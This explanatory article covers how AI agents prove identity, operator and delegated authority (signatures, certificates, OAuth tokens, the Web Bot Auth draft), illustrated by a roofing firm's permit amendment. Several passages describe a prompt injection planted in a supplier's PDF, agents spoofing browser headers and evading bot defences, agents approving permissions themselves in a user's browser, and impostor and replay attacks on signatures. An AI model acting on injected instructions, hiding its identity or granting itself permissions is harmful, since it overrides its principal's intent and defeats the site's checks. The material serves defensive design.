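# How autonomous agents prove what they are and who controls them

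## What does an outside party need to know about an agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Agents book flights, write code, file forms and pay bills, and most of this work requires contacting someone else's computer. The outside party is the website, bank or public office being contacted, which has to decide whether to do what the agent asks. Institutions settled the same problem for human customers long ago with identity cards, passwords, signatures and powers of attorney. Engineers call the computer version identity and access management, and they are still working out how much of it applies to agents.

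A hypothetical roofing firm holds a city permit to reshingle a house. When the crew strips the old roof, it finds rotten boards, and replacing them requires an amended permit and a further fee of $120. The office manager gives the paperwork to an agent that the firm rents from a software company. The software company runs the same product for several hundred building contractors and built it on a language model developed by an AI laboratory. The city's permit office then receives an online request to amend the permit and charge the fee to the firm's card.

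At a counter, a clerk could have asked the office manager for her driving licence, and might have known her anyway. The city's web server has only the request and whatever evidence came with it. The office needs answers to at least six questions:

1. Is this software or a person?
2. Which software is it, and which running copy?
3. Who operates it?
4. For whom does it act?
5. What may it do?
6. Who answers if it goes wrong?

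Other lists are shorter. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) says third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions it needs. It doesn't separately list the company that runs the agent, though in the permit case the software company may be the easiest party to identify. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, asks the public separate questions about how to identify agents, authenticate them, authorize them and log what they do. The proposed project would start with agents inside an enterprise that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for a possible later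 round, and the roofer's agent is one of these to the city. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments.

### Why one answer does not give the next

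The city's website might detect from the speed of the clicks that a visitor is software, but that doesn't establish whether anyone authorized it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* points out that bot-detection systems exist mainly to block automation, not to validate properly authorized agents. A site that relies on them will therefore turn away the roofer's agent along with the scrapers and ticket touts. The site can also fail to detect the agent if the office manager gives it her password, because the site may mistake it for her.

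The request might name the product and its version. Several hundred contractors use that product, though, and on a busy morning the software company may have a thousand copies running. Each running copy is an instance. One instance may have picked up a bad instruction from an earlier task while the rest work normally, and an office that wants to stop that copy without cutting off every contractor in the city has to be able to tell instances apart. (Anybody can type a product name into a request, so the name alone is weak evidence in any case.)

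Knowing the kind of software can matter for reasons other than fraud. South and colleagues describe a hypothetical physician whose agent uses an ordinary login to enter a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens the whole patient record, which includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone and attaches a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks.

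The operator is the party that runs the agent and controls its keys, here the software company. Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be. NIST's *Glossary* defines it more narrowly, as the claimant proving that it possesses and controls something already tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. If the city authenticates the software company, it knows whose system sent the request, but not which of the company's customers wanted a permit amended, or whether any of them did.

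An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and gets its authority from, which here is the roofing firm. Delegation is when a principal grants limited authority to an agent that keeps its own identity. Proof that the firm delegated something to this agent would not show what the agent is allowed to do. The firm may have only let it look up inspection dates.

Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do, and the limits on actions, resources, amounts and times make up the scope of its authority. Authorization involves two decisions here, because the firm decides what its agent may do on its behalf and the city decides what the firm itself may do. If the firm instructs its agent to amend permit 4418, which belongs to a competitor, the city should refuse even though the delegation is genuine.

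Suppose the amendment passes every check but is still wrong because the agent entered 14 boards where the crew needed 40, and the inspector fails the job. Attribution means establishing which agent, operator or principal was behind an action, often after the fact, and it depends on records that nobody could have altered undetected. South and colleagues call this property auditability and distinguish it from authentication and authorization. With good records, the city can trace the amendment to the software company and through it to the firm, but whether the firm, the software company or the laboratory should pay for the second inspection depends on contract and law.

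### Keys, signatures, certificates, tokens and credentials

Most of the evidence that could accompany the agent's request rests on public-key cryptography. A program generates two related keys, in effect very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and others can check the signature with the public key. In other uses, people encrypt messages with the public key, and the owner decrypts them with the private key. Deriving the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse would take an impractical amount of computing, so the software company can safely publish its public key on its home page. However, a key doesn't contain its owner's name, so proving control of a private key doesn't show who controls it. A thief who copies the key can give the same proof.

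A digital signature ties a message to a private key. To sign the request, the agent's software typically first runs the text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The software then computes the signature from that string and the private key. The city's server uses the public key to check the signature against the text, and the check fails if somebody along the way changed permit 4417 to 4471. According to NIST, a signature protects authenticity and integrity and supports non-repudiation (the signer cannot easily deny the message later), but it does not provide confidentiality or protect against replay. Somebody who recorded the whole signed request could send it again on Wednesday, the check would pass, and the firm would pay $120 twice. To prevent this, protocols include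 a nonce, a value that never repeats with the same key, and the server rejects any nonce it has already seen.

A certificate supplies the missing name. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority binds an identifier to a public key and signs the document with its own private key. Browsers rely on certificates whenever they open a secure website. The city's server already holds the public keys of the authorities it trusts, so it can check the authority's signature, read the software company's public key from the certificate and use that key to check the request. Under NIST's definition, the certificate also indicates that the named party has sole control of the matching private key, which is hard to believe when an operator has copied one key onto a thousand machines. The identifier is often just an internet domain, and a fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for a domain he owns.

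Access tokens deal with permission. OAuth is a system that lets one application use an account on another, and the IETF's *RFC 6750*, one of the specifications behind it, describes an access token as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client". The client presents this string instead of the owner's login. In the permit case, the office manager would log in to the city's site herself and approve a list of what the agent may do. The city's server would then issue a string to the agent, which would attach it to each later request. The common kind is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on the security habits of early agent deployments, therefore warns that bearer tokens and fixed API keys (long passwords that programs use to call other programs) do not prove identity.

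Verifiable credentials are signed digital statements about a party that an outside party can check, like digital driving licences, degree certificates or passports. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for them. An issuer signs claims about a subject, a holder keeps the credential and presents it, and a verifier checks it. A state licensing board could issue the roofing firm's contractor licence in this form. The firm would be the subject, its agent could be the holder, and the city's permit office would be the verifier. The standard allows the holder and subject to differ, as when a parent holds a child's credential. Verification establishes that a credential is authentic and current but, under the standard, it does not establish that the claims are true. The roofing firm could issue itself a credential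 claiming that it has a licence, and the signature would pass. The city therefore has to decide beforehand which issuers to trust about licences.

### Why methods made for people fit agents badly

The rules for proving identity online are mostly written for people. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, sets out NIST's rules for people who use government systems, such as employees, contractors and private individuals. Its glossary lists organisations, devices and software as possible subjects, but then limits the term to natural persons. It also defines reauthentication, the repeated check during a long session, as confirming the user's "continued presence and intent", but an agent has no presence to confirm.

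*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers, regulations and industry reports, identifies a few properties of agents that make authentication methods designed for people a poor fit. Authenticating a person relies on something they are, have or know, anchored in one body that persists. An agent has no fingerprint to check, and although it can hold a secret, so can a copy of it. Copies are easy to make, and duplicating a model file, a container image (the packaged program) or an API key produces one that no cryptographic test can distinguish from the original. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no dependable way to pick out one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones.

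Copying becomes a practical problem when many instances run at once. Hundreds of them can present the same credential at the same moment, and in a vote or a reputation system one party can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. At the permit office, fifty copies of one agent might take every inspection slot for the week. Agents also start sub-agents. The roofer's agent may give the form to one helper and the payment to another, so the city receives requests from a program the office manager has never heard of. A copy may also exist for only a few seconds, less time than an ordinary login session.

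Because of all this, "the agent's identity" can refer to several different things. Otsuka and colleagues separate four levels, which look like this in the permit case:

| Level | What it identifies | Typical evidence | Permit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and architecture | Model card, hash of the weights | The laboratory's language model, the same for every customer |
| Agent | A particular configuration: instructions, persona, tools | Agent card, hash of the instructions | The product as the software company set it up for this firm |
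| Workload | One running process | Short-lived certificate or token | The copy that sent the request at 9.40 |
| Delegated | Authority derived from a person or organisation | Access token | The firm's permission to amend permit 4417 |

Evidence at one level does not establish facts at another. For instance, a model card is a developer's description of a model, but it does not cryptographically guarantee that the described model is the one running.

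An agent may also act differently on the same prompt, because language models usually pick each word partly at random and the result also depends on what else the agent has read. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that behaviour cannot serve as a signal of identity. Ramil and colleagues, by contrast, base part of their scheme on a "behavioural fingerprint" of performance measurements over time, meant to catch an operator that registers one model and secretly runs another. Both could be right, since averages over many runs may be steadier than any single answer, but the permit office gets only one request and has no history to average.

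Like an agent's credentials, a passport doesn't predict what its bearer will do, and a human clerk given the same instruction twice may do two different things. But people also have legal standing and a body that is hard to duplicate, so others can find them and hold them responsible. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent has no legal personhood and takes its identity from a human or organisational principal, so accountability depends entirely on the link between the agent and that principal.

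That link is often weak in practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software vendor that sells products in this area, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use logins inherited from human staff. If the software company gives all its instances one shared key, the city cannot tell the roofer's agent from the plumber's.

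Even a separate key for every instance would leave a gap, because current methods authenticate what Otsuka and colleagues call the container (the token or certificate) and not the content (the model, its instructions or what it is about to do). Suppose the roofer's agent reads a supplier's PDF containing a hidden instruction to name a different contractor on the permit. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection. If the agent complies, the city receives an amendment that nobody at the firm wanted, even though the signature is valid, the token is current and the permit belongs to the firm.

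Sources disagree about how much new machinery this requires. Otsuka and colleagues write that the identity systems built for human users have "collapsed" under agents and that their replacement must start from first principles. NIST's post describes most of the problems as decades-old mistakes, such as shared passwords and overly broad permissions, and proposes building on existing standards. South and colleagues also extend OAuth instead of replacing it. Otsuka and colleagues' findings are closer to NIST's position than their language is. Their survey rates credentials for running processes as production-ready and reports that the payments company Block already uses them in production. "Collapsed" therefore seems too strong for the problem of identifying who an outside party is dealing with. It is much more accurate for chains of sub-agents, where the survey found no deployed protocol that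 could prove which person had authorized an action taken three or four steps down the chain.

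## How can a website check which operator sent a request?

Every web request starts with headers, short labelled lines of text that come before any form data. One of them, the User-Agent header, names the software making the request, and website administrators have used it for decades to recognise automated visitors. The sender writes this line and can put anything in it, so a company name there doesn't prove to the permit office whose software sent the request. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to their own test sites and found that one of them, Crawl4AI, replaced its real browser version with an older one in the header. A site that read only the header would have missed this, but they caught it because a script on the page could get the version from the browser in a second way.

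The header also causes problems for honest agents. Many of them use Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, and may have to identify themselves as Chromium for pages to display properly. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent's operator may also want sites to distinguish its traffic from everyone else's, and the same line of text has to serve both purposes.

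IP addresses, the numbers that route traffic to a machine, are harder to fake, and some operators publish lists of the ones their agents use. But the roofer's software company probably rents its machines from a cloud provider. Both companies then list the same addresses, and there is little to show whether a request came from the software company or from the provider's next tenant. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. Other operators avoid recognisable addresses. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the cloud version of an agent called BrowserUse arrived from 35 networks and another, Skyvern, from 34. Both companies advertise residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. An agent on the office manager's laptop would share her address, so the city couldn't use the address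 to tell them apart.

The software company could instead agree on a secret password with each website. This works for a handful of partners, but an agent may visit any site on the web, and the company would have to arrange a secret with each one beforehand and contact the site again whenever that secret changed. If the company gave every site the same secret, any site could pose as the agent at the others. Even if only two parties share a secret, either of them could have written a given message. If the firm later disputed the $120 fee, the city couldn't use the message to prove that it hadn't written the request itself.

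### What a signed request contains

Meunier, of the web traffic and security company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, drafted a scheme called Web Bot Auth. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. An operator publishes its public keys at a web address, and its agents sign their requests with the matching private keys. The site that receives a request fetches the public key and checks the signature. The operator and the site need no earlier contact. Most of the signing method comes from HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF's working group released its first version on 1 September 2026, and that version expires in March 2027 unless something replaces it.

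A signed request carries three additional headers. Meunier and Major give a short example, which breaks down as follows:

| Header | Part | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | address | signer.example.com | Where to find the sender's public keys |
| Signature-Input | covered parts | "@authority", "signature-agent" | Which parts of the request the signature protects |
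| | created | 1700000000 | When the agent signed |
| | expires | 1700011111 | When the signature stops being valid |
| | keyid | ba3e64== | Which of the sender's keys to use |
| | tag | web-bot-auth | Which scheme the signature belongs to |
| Signature | value | abc== | The signature itself, shortened here |

The `@authority` part is the host name of the site receiving the request, so in the permit case it would be the city's. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so 1700000000 is the evening of 14 November 2023. The keyid is a hash of the public key, so anyone who has the key can recompute the keyid, and nobody can choose it freely.

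To make the signature, the agent's software writes out a short text containing the host name, the Signature-Agent address and everything in Signature-Input, and signs that text with the private key. The signature therefore covers both times, so a thief who changes the expiry to a later time makes the signature invalid. The signature also has to cover the Signature-Agent address, because otherwise someone handling the request in transit could replace the software company's address with another.

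All three headers also carry a label, `sig` in the example, because a request can have more than one signature. Suppose the roofer's agent works through a browser that another company runs in the cloud. The agent can sign the request, and the browser company can add a second signature that covers the first. The city then has evidence that the browser company forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorized the company to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other specifications.

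### How the city checks it

The city's server, or a proxy that sits in front of it, goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If they are malformed, it can reject the request.
2. It ignores any signature without the web-bot-auth tag.
3. It looks for the key among those it already holds for the Signature-Agent address.
4. If it doesn't have the key, it fetches the list of keys from that address.
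5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request that arrived, then checks the signature and the expiry time.

The list of keys is called a key directory. By default it sits at a fixed path that the draft reserves on every domain, so a server that knows the domain can find it. The server must fetch the directory over an encrypted connection (HTTPS) and must not follow a redirect to another address. In Meunier and Major's example, the directory holds one key with start and expiry dates 30 days apart, and the server may keep its copy for up to one day. During that time, the city can use the copy to check the agent's later requests without contacting the software company again.

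An operator can also publish its keys somewhere on a domain other than the reserved path. This proves less, because HTTPS authenticates the host but not the individual page. On a hosting service where customers have their own pages, a key on one of those pages doesn't necessarily belong to the company that owns the domain. A key at the reserved path does belong to the domain's operator, assuming only the operator can publish there.

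The fetch is risky because an unknown sender chooses the address. An attacker could direct the city's server to a machine inside the city's private network or to an enormous file. The server should refuse internal addresses and limit the size of the response and the time it waits. Operators can also make verification fail by accident. A software company that puts its key directory behind a bot blocker will shut out the servers trying to verify its agents, because those servers are bots too.

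If the fetch fails, the city can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise sites to classify a request as verified if every check passes, invalid if a check fails, and unverified if the server couldn't get the information it needed to decide. If sites treated unverified requests as invalid, then whenever one company's directory went down, every site that needed a fresh copy would treat that company's agents as forgers.

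### Why the server has to look up the address and the key together

If a programmer writing the third step files the keys by keyid alone, an impostor can take over another operator's name. A programmer might do this because the keyid is already unique to one key worldwide, which makes the address look redundant.

The impostor first publishes his own key on his own domain and sends the city a properly signed request. The city's server fetches his directory and saves the key. He then signs a second request with the same key, but puts the software company's address in the Signature-Agent header. The server finds the keyid among its saved keys and checks the signature, which passes because the impostor signed the request with that key. It then reads the address in the header and records the software company as the sender.

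The software company can't see this happening, because the city's server never contacts the company's directory. It also can't stop the impostor's requests from passing, even by replacing all its keys, because the requests don't use any of them.

Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and key as a pair. The city's server would find no entry pairing the software company's address with the impostor's key. It would then fetch the company's directory, fail to find the key there, and have no basis for attributing the request to the company.

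Similar care applies to lists of keys compiled by third parties, like the lists of IP addresses that already circulate. A site may use a key from such a list to check signatures. It may link the result to the operator's address only if the list includes an unexpired statement that ties the key to that address and is signed with the same key. Without that statement, the site knows only that the sender holds the key.

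### What a valid signature proves

If the roofer's request passes every check, the city knows that someone with one of the private keys signed the covered parts of the request, and that the software company's domain was publishing the matching public key when the server fetched it. According to Meunier and Major, this doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

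The signature leads to a web address, and the HTTPS certificate for that address names a domain. The protocol doesn't identify who owns the domain, so the city has to learn from another source, perhaps a contract or an earlier phone call, that it belongs to the software company. The protocol stops a fraudster from using the company's real address, but he can register a domain that differs by one letter and sign his requests correctly. Those requests will pass every check under his own domain, which a hurried clerk would mistake for the company's.

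If requests signed under an address have caused no problems for six months, the city can recognise later requests as coming from the same source, even if that source has moved to other machines or changed its keys. Without knowing the operator's legal name, the city can limit how many requests the address may make per hour, search its logs for the address, or block it. A blocked operator can still start again under a new address, and the draft includes nothing to prevent this. Meunier and Major aim the protocol at honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Blocking an address hurts an operator in proportion to the reputation it has built there, so the software company would lose a lot and a spammer with a new domain almost nothing.

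One address can also stand for many customers, as with Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service, which lets customers operate a browser in the cloud. Cloudflare's URL Scanner uses the same service to inspect web pages. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the two have different signatures, and that only the scanner qualifies for the company's list of verified bots, because the bot's owner directs its traffic. The roofer's software company is closer to Browser Rendering, because its customers decide what the agents do. The company could give each contractor's agent its own key and directory so that the city can tell them apart, as the draft recommends for agents that an operator wants sites to distinguish. The draft also warns against tying a key to an individual human, since sites could then use it to track that person.

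A signature also does not show that an AI was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity just as well.

### Reusing someone else's signature

In the draft's example, the signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours. It covers the name of the site, but not the page, the type of request or the contents of any form. Until it expires, anyone who copies the three headers can attach them to any request to the same site.

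Say the roofer's agent signs a request this way at 9.40 to look up an inspection date. At noon, someone who has copied the headers attaches them to a request to cancel permit 4417. The signature is still valid, because nothing it covers has changed, and the city's server records the cancellation as coming from the software company's agent. The cancellation should fail if the city also requires an access token, because the thief doesn't have one, but if the city treats a valid signature as permission, the firm loses its permit. The thief couldn't use the headers at the county's website, because the signature covers the city's host name.

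An attacker must first obtain the headers. HTTPS hides them from ordinary eavesdroppers, so they are more likely to leak from a proxy that decrypts traffic for the site or from a log file that contains whole requests.

An agent can narrow all this by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What a copied signature is still good for until it expires |
|---|---|
| Host name only | Any request to any page of the site |
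| Host name and type of request | The same type of request, such as a form submission, to any page |
| Host name, type and path | The same type of request to the same page, with different form contents |
| Full address, type and a hash of the contents | An exact repeat of the original request |
| All of these and a nonce that the server records | Nothing, once the original has arrived |

The draft requires only the host name or the full address. The other fields are optional, including the hash of the contents, on the grounds that most automated requests just fetch a page and have no contents to protect. That makes sense for a search crawler, but it is a poor default for an agent that pays fees, because the contents of its requests matter most.

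The fourth row still allows a double charge. Only a nonce that is never reused prevents that, and the draft doesn't require one. The city can ask for one by refusing the first request and telling the agent what to include in a new signature. The city then has to keep a record of every nonce it has accepted, and if it runs several servers, they all have to share that record. Otherwise a thief could send copies of a request to two servers at the same moment and have both accepted.

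Operators can also save resources by signing as little as possible. Creating a new signature for every request takes computing time, and reusing one saves bandwidth because modern web connections compress repeated headers. Meunier and Major don't think these savings justify reuse, because anybody who sees a reusable signature can use it too. They also recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is a loose limit if the signature covers only the host name. Some of the sample signatures they publish for testing software last a hundred years, but they warn readers not to copy those settings.

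### Changing keys and losing them

Routine key changes are easy. The software company publishes the new key beside the old one, begins signing with it, and removes the old one when it expires. The city recognises the agent throughout because it keeps its records under the address, not the key.

Key theft is harder to deal with. Suppose the city's server fetches the company's directory at 9.00 on Monday and stores it for a day. At 9.05 the company discovers that somebody has copied its private key, and immediately deletes the matching public key from the directory. The city's server is not due to fetch the directory again until 9.00 on Tuesday, so for almost 24 hours the thief can sign new requests and the city will accept them as the company's. Other sites stored their copies at other times, so the stolen key stops working at a different hour on each, and the protocol gives the company no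 way to warn them.

Removing a key this way is not revocation, and Meunier and Major state that the draft doesn't define a way to revoke keys. They call short signature lifetimes the only measure that acts faster. That is true for a stolen signature, which expires, but short lifetimes help little against a stolen key, because the thief can keep making new signatures with it.

The company could tell sites to store its directory for five minutes instead of a day. Sites would then fetch it far more often, and a short outage at the company would leave more of them without a current copy. A day of exposure may be tolerable for an agent that reads web pages, but less so for one that spends money. A careful permit office could refetch the directory before accepting any payment, whatever storage time the company has set.

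### Who signs and who checks

Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents in January and February 2026 and report signature headers only for ChatGPT Agent. Signing didn't obviously help it. Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks visitors' browsers in the background, left ChatGPT Agent stuck on its verification page. The researchers suspect that something in the agent's headers was the cause, but they don't say which header. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, neither of which they describe as signing, got past every defence in the study when running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. In these tests, an agent could get further by resembling a person than by signing its requests. However, the team tested free defences with default settings, so the result doesn't show how a site that checks signatures would have treated ChatGPT Agent.

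In March 2026, Google introduced Google-Agent, the name used by agents that run on its machines and browse at a user's request. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reported that the company was experimenting with Web Bot Auth. According to Google's *Changelog* (2026), instructions for checking the signatures followed on 4 May, as some of its bots began signing requests. A Google employee co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, but the instructions, *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, are cautious. Not all of Google's bots sign their requests, and those that do don't sign every one. Google recommends that sites continue to check IP addresses, User-Agent headers and reverse DNS (the domain name registered for an IP address), because decades of systems and policies depend on those methods.

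Cloudflare signs requests from its own products and checks the signatures of agents that visit its customers' sites. It also keeps a public directory of bots, where it can list the address of a bot's keys and whether the operator or its end users control what the bot does. W3Techs, a web survey firm cited by Fayolle and colleagues, found that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. A site behind such a proxy can let the proxy check signatures instead of writing its own software, but this gives the proxy company some influence over which agents get in. The vendor blog StudioMeyer also lists Akamai and Amazon's AgentCore Browser as supporters, but the blog alone is weak evidence.

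Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much agent traffic is signed. The nearest thing is a chart that Cloudflare (2026) added to its statistics site in April, showing how many websites have adopted various standards for agents. The chart, in Cloudflare's *AI Insights*, covers the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding kinds of site where the standards would make little sense. It doesn't measure signed traffic, because a site can adopt the standards without ever receiving a signed request. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* describes the web as "not very" ready for agents.

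The format is also still changing. Earlier versions of the draft specified a different form of the Signature-Agent header, and some agents still send it. Sites may accept the old form but don't have to. The IETF (2026) agenda for the working group's July meeting allotted 40 minutes to this draft and another 40 to a rival need, a way for bots to authenticate anonymously. An operator that signs today may have to change its software more than once before the standard is finished.

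### What an unsigned request tells a site

Meunier and Major think a website can learn almost nothing from a missing signature. It doesn't show whether the sender is a bot or a person, or whether the sender is hiding anything. People's browsers don't sign requests under this scheme, and neither do most of the agents that Fayolle's team tested.

The city could infer little from a missing signature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 requests to the permit office come from agents, and that only 5 requests, all from agents, are signed. Then 95 of the 995 unsigned requests would come from agents, so finding no signature should lower the city's estimate of the chance that a request came from an agent from 10% to about 9.5%.

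If 90 of the 100 agents signed, only 10 of the 910 unsigned requests, or about 1%, would come from agents. So as signing spreads, a missing signature becomes better evidence that the visitor is a person. The claim that a missing signature is no evidence is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is close to right when few agents sign. The remaining unsigned agents would also include a larger share whose operators had a reason not to sign. To catch those, a site would need other evidence, such as how the browser is configured or how fast it fills in a form.

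## How can an agent show on whose behalf it acts?

The software company's signature on a request doesn't show which of its customers wants to amend a permit. The quickest fix is for the office manager to give the agent her username and password for the city's website. The agent then logs in as her, so the city's records show that she amended permit 4417 at 9.40.

This is called impersonation. The agent uses its principal's login, so the outside party sees only the principal. The term doesn't imply fraud, and in this case the office manager handed over the password willingly. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, so the city's records would show that an agent amended the permit on the roofing firm's behalf.

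### Why agents borrow their principals' logins

Giving agents personal and workplace logins "has quickly become a common pattern", according to NIST's August 2026 post on early agent deployments. NIST based its account on public comments and conversations with people in the field, and it doesn't estimate how many people share logins this way.

Convenience probably explains much of it, because a password works on any site with a login page, while delegation works only on sites that support it. Some people install an agent on their own computer under their own user account, so it can open whatever they can without being given a password. NIST also warns that an agent may ask for a login halfway through a task, and a person who wants the task finished may well type it in.

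One-time codes don't stop an agent from logging in as the customer, because the customer can give it the code as well as the password. Help Net Security's product announcement *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes agents that collect both. Nothing in the resulting session shows that an agent took part.

Suppose the agent enters 14 boards instead of 40. The city's records show that the office manager typed 14. If she says the agent did it, the city can't check, and she could also blame the agent for her own typing error. NIST considers this gap particularly serious for payments and health records, where nobody should be able to deny making a transaction. The password also lets the agent do everything she can do on the site, including cancelling permits and changing the card on file.

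A Web Bot Auth signature would help a little. The city could see that the software company's system was using the office manager's login, but not whether she had agreed to that. A thief who had bought her password could rent the same agent, and his requests would look much like hers.

Companies differ in how much access they allow agents. Help Net Security reports that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September 2026, and that JPMorgan Chase ended outside agents' direct access to customer accounts in October. According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, an account of a vendor's webinar, United Airlines said in November that it would block unauthorized agents after seeing unintended purchases and account changes. Delta's policy lets agents book through customers' own accounts and makes the customers responsible for overseeing them. But the airline can't tell from the login whether a customer,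 her agent or an intruder made the booking.

### Giving permission without giving the password

OAuth 2.0 replaces the shared password with an access token. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar is the client, the software that requests access, and the airline's system is the resource server, which holds the data. An authorization server requests the traveller's permission and issues the access token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that contacts an outside service as one more client.

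In the permit case, the city runs both the authorization server, which is its login server, and the resource server, which is its permit system. The usual sequence has seven steps:

1. The software company's system opens the city's login page in the office manager's browser. The link includes the software's client identifier, the permissions it wants, and the address to which the city should send her afterwards.
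2. She logs in on the city's page, so her password goes only to the city.
3. The page lists the permissions, and she approves them.
4. The city sends her browser back to the software company's address with a one-time code.
5. The software company's server sends that code straight to the city's login server.
6. The login server returns an access token.
7. The agent attaches the token to each request that it makes to the permit system.

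At step 4, the city puts a code in the browser instead of the token because addresses that pass through a browser can leak through its history or a malicious extension. To make a leaked code useless, the software company generates a random secret before step 1, includes only a hash of it in the link, and reveals the secret at step 5. A thief with the code doesn't have the secret and can't work it out from the hash. OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the framework, requires this method, which is called Proof Key for Code Exchange.

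South and colleagues note that access under OAuth can continue when the user is absent, which suits an agent that works overnight. However, the sequence protects the office manager only if she approves the permissions herself. An agent that controls her browser, where she may already be logged in to the city's site, can click "approve" at step 3. It can also skip OAuth and fill in the ordinary web form. South's white paper warns that such agents bypass the controls companies built for software clients.

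OpenID Connect adds a way to find out who logged in. Suppose the city lets contractors use an account run by the state. At step 2, the city sends the office manager to the state's login page. The state, as the OpenID provider, confirms who she is and returns a signed ID token to the city. The token contains her account number, the time and the city's identifier as the intended recipient. It contains nothing about permits, and the permit system should refuse it if the agent presents it as permission to amend a permit.

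### A token that names the firm and the agent

An ordinary access token often identifies both the user and the client, which already improves on a borrowed password. But here the client is the software company's product, which several hundred contractors share. The on-behalf-of pattern adds a separate field for the party that is acting. The city's login server might issue this token, in which all the values are invented and the addresses shortened:

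```json
{
  "iss": "login.city.example",
  "sub": "contractor-2093",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-61.software.example" },
  "client_id": "software.example",
  "aud": "permits.city.example",
  "scope": "permit:read permit:amend fee:pay",
  "iat": 1796135700,
  "exp": 1796136600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Xk81..." }
}
```

The `sub` field, short for subject, identifies the principal, here the roofing firm's account with the city. The `act` field, short for actor, identifies the agent that the software company set up for the firm. The login server issued the token at 9.35 New York time on 1 December 2026, and the token expires at 9.50. The server signs all of this before sending it, but anybody who obtains the token can read it.

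When the agent's request arrives at 9.40, the permit system makes five checks on the token:

| Check | What the permit system does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verifies the token with the login server's public key | Anyone could write a token for any contractor |
| Issuer (`iss`) | Confirms that the token comes from a login server it trusts | A fraudster could set up his own login server and sign tokens there |
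| Audience (`aud`) | Confirms that the token is for the permit system | A dishonest employee in the parking department could reuse a token that an agent had sent there |
| Scope (`scope`) | Confirms that the list includes `permit:amend` | An agent with permission to look up inspection dates could amend a permit |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Compares 9.50 with the current time | A token from an old log file would still work |

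The first two checks depend on each other. The permit system has to take the public key from its own record for the city's login server. If it fetched the key from an address given in the token, a fraudster could point it to his own key. An impostor can exploit a careless lookup under Web Bot Auth in much the same way.

A token can pass all five checks and still not justify the request. The permit system must check its own records to see whether permit 4417 belongs to contractor 2093. It should also check who is presenting the token. The `cnf` field contains a hash of the agent's public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies the token can't produce that signature. NIST recommends this method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), to protect against token theft.

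The `act` field is only as reliable as the login server's check of the agent. If the server copied the agent's name from the request without checking it, any program could claim to be agent 61. South's white paper therefore separates authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the user and recording what she agreed to delegate. The office manager's password authenticates her, but logging in doesn't show that she agreed to anything.

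The `sub` field raises a different problem, because a firm can't log in. The office manager does, and the city has to know that she may act for the firm. Perhaps she left in October and nobody closed her account. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar at which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed existing government systems on this point. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Finland has a service, Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, that other websites can query in real time to see whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. A city without such a register has to rely on whatever the firm wrote when it opened the account. (Whether the office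 manager's approval binds the firm is a legal question.)

### A delegation that the user signs

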